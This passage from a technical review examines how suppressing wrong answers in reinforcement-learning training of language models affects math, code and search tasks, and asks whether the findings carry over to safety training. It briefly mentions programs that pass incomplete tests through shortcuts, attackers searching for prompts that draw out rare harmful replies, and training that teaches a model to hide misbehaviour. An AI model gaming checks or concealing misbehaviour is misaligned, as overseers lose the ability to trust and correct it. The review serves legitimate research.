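Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems, testing each half against DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both. Suppression alone looked much less effective than it had before.

| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
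| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Improved | Improved; pass@32 similar to DAPO | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | No steady progress; some garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

Zhu and colleagues had their clearest success with the first model. Its developers had already trained it heavily on mathematics, so its alternatives to a wrong step were often good. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training eventually shifted probability from wrong answers to irrelevant tokens, much as gradient ascent on a fixed dataset does.

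The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of suppression alone, and Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The settings also suggest that Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of samples, while Zhu and colleagues made four. The last of the 16 updates therefore used samples from a noticeably older version of the model. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the garbled text.

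Both groups found that a little promotion of right answers prevents the decline. Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, and training stayed stable. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. In their final comparison, the one-tenth weighting beat DAPO on all three models, but only by about one point on average over five reasoning tests. Their own method, which temporarily gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones, beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. They chose each model's best checkpoint using the same five tests, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

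### When only failures can be trusted

Many checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program with a bug may still pass two or three tests. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found that 20.7% of those that passed the public tests were wrong. On TACO, another set, the figure was 64.5%. Rewarding every program that passes therefore also rewards shortcuts that the tests miss.

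Their method, NOPO, never promotes an answer. It applies the NPO loss, whose push fades once an answer is well below its reference probability, to fresh answers that failed the check. If $c$ of the $G$ answers to a problem passed, the loss for that problem is

$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i \text{ failed}} L_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

The factor $c/G$ is the share of answers that passed. If all of them failed, the factor is zero and training skips the problem, because there is no evidence that the probability taken from those answers would move to useful ones. If a share $f$ of the answers fail, the total weight on suppression is proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is largest when half of them fail.

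Xu and colleagues trained models with the incomplete checks, then scored them with complete ones. The averages below cover three programming tests, one logic puzzle test and one mathematics test. The last two columns are for CodeContests.

| Training | Average, 16 tries, Qwen3-4B | Average, 16 tries, Qwen3-8B | 1 try, Qwen3-4B | 512 tries, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.9% | 44.9% | 25.0% | 51.1% |
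| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 50.7% | 48.8% | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% | 26.9% | 67.0% |

GRPO was easily the best method for getting a single answer. NOPO barely improved the first try, but after 512 tries it solved 160 of the 239 problems, compared with 122 for the original model. It failed on only two problems that the original could solve. GRPO increased the share of passing programs that were wrong, while NOPO reduced it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

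NOPO had the best average in nine of the ten combinations of model and test. The exception was mathematics on Qwen3-8B, where the model checked its own answers and identified only 8.8% of the wrong ones, so NOPO had few to suppress.

The main results test models on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the incomplete checks. NOPO's advantage also carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5% on three other programming benchmarks with NOPO, compared with 23.3% with GRPO and 23.7% with no training. Entropy could still grow out of control in long runs, so the researchers kept the last checkpoint from before that happened.

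### Why fresh samples make suppression safer

In unlearning, the answer to suppress is in the training data, so gradient ascent pushes it down at full strength ($1-p$ for a single token) on every pass. When the model samples its own wrong answers, an answer with probability $p$ comes up only a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average push per sample is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Push from a stored answer | Average push from a fresh sample |
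|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

For rare answers, the last column is almost the same as $p$, the push of the unlikelihood loss. Fresh sampling therefore makes gradient ascent fade without a threshold or a reference model. It also avoids most of the squeezing caused by suppressing text the model would never have written.

One of Xu and colleagues' comparisons fits this account. They trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and tested it on three other sets of programming problems. Plain suppression of fresh wrong answers averaged 38.7%, and replacing it with the NPO loss gave 38.5%. NPO's fading push, which had kept models from collapsing in unlearning, did not help here, presumably because the push from plain suppression was already fading. Adding the factor $c/G$ raised the average to 41.4%.

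Suppressing an unwanted output works only if its probability moves to a good alternative. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of MATH problems in one try and 96.9% within 256 tries, so a right answer was nearly always among its possible outputs. A model that has memorised one answer about an invented author has no such alternative.

### Wrong answers that contain right steps

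Fresh samples don't prevent likelihood displacement. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update on a mathematics problem changed the probability of the right answers. They repeated this for many problems, starting from the same model each time. For some problems the probability hardly rose, and for others it fell. When they ignored the wrong answers in the update, the probability of the right ones often rose several times as much.

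Right answers became less likely because they overlapped with the wrong answers being penalised. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed all the primes correctly, then left out 29 at the end and gave 8 instead of 9. Training penalised every token of that answer equally, including the steps it shared with the right ones. As in DPO, the model's internal states for the two answers were similar, so making the wrong answer less likely did the same to the right one.

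GRPO's reward scaling also weakens the natural fading of suppression. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are wrong, each wrong answer gets a weight of −1. If only one is wrong, it gets −2.65. Total suppression still falls as errors become rarer, but more slowly than with a fixed penalty.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests after training on right answers only, compared with 41.1% for GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers. Removing or reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most hurt the right ones gave 41.9%. These gaps are small, but this selective method also beat GRPO on the three other models tested, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. *GRAIL* (2026), which gives more weight to the tokens it identifies as important, reached its highest peak accuracy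 on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B when it reweighted only the wrong answers. The important tokens were concentrated around the errors in wrong answers but spread over many steps in right answers.

Displacement can become severe when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 models that learned to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the probability of right answers stagnated and then declined while the reward was still rising. After about 120 steps, that probability dropped sharply, entropy surged, and the model then produced nonsense.

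Two things made this worse than in training on ordinary mathematics. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer, so training kept punishing good searches. Also, because the model hadn't written the search results, they made whatever it wrote next less probable. Adding a penalty that applies only when an answer's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible, stopped the collapse. Average scores were 45.2% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 37.1% higher for the 7-billion-parameter model.

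### Reusing old answers

Sampling is expensive, so developers often store answers and train on them repeatedly. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, worked out where such training ends up if the stored set never changes. Let $\rho$ be the total weight on wrong answers divided by the total weight on right ones. Suppose that at some point in an answer, a token makes up a share $a$ of the right examples and $b$ of the wrong ones, each counted by weight. If training settles at all, the token's probability settles at

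$$\frac{a - \rho b}{1 - \rho}$$

For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the resting point is 0.2 with no suppression, 0.12 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.025 at $\rho = 0.2$. When $\rho$ is above about 0.22, the resting point would have to be a negative probability, which is impossible, so training never settles and keeps pushing the token's probability toward zero. A token that occurs only in wrong answers has no resting point at any strength of suppression. If $\rho$ reaches 1, stable training is impossible in general.

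Moderate suppression can still help. In a simulated task with continuous actions, raising $\rho$ from zero first increased the reward beyond what was achievable with right examples alone, but raising it further caused collapse. Not suppressing examples that were already very unlikely prevented the collapse, while not suppressing nearby ones did not.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a fixed set of right and wrong answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their method pushes less against a wrong answer as that answer becomes less probable. The model trained this way solved 15.7% of new puzzles within eight tries, compared with 14.0% when trained on right answers only. When trained with DPO on the same set, it solved 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with 99% under the new method. The gain over training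 on right answers only is tentative because each setting was run only twice.

An older remedy is to add a constant to all the rewards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the constant must generally be large enough to leave no reward negative if it is to guarantee stability, which effectively removes the suppression. Adding a constant would make no difference on average with fresh samples, but it changes what the model learns from old ones.

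### Does this carry over to safety training?

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, and from Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters. Refusals can't be checked as reliably as answers in those domains, because whether a model should refuse depends on the request and its context. Developers instead use other models as graders, and these make mistakes.

Safety training resembles the problem that Xu and colleagues studied, since a judge may recognise a blatantly harmful reply more reliably than it can confirm that a reply is harmless. But their method skips any problem on which every sample fails. The model would therefore get no training on requests that it always answers harmfully, which are the ones where it needs training most. Training would first have to promote a refusal or another safe reply to those requests.

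The natural fading is also less desirable here, because suppression stops when harmful replies stop appearing among the samples, which can happen long before the model can no longer give them. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 samples will contain none about 85% of the time. A rare error does little harm in mathematics, but an attacker can search for a prompt that makes a rare harmful reply common, and training on ordinary requests would never have included that prompt. More generally, penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide the misbehaviour without removing it.
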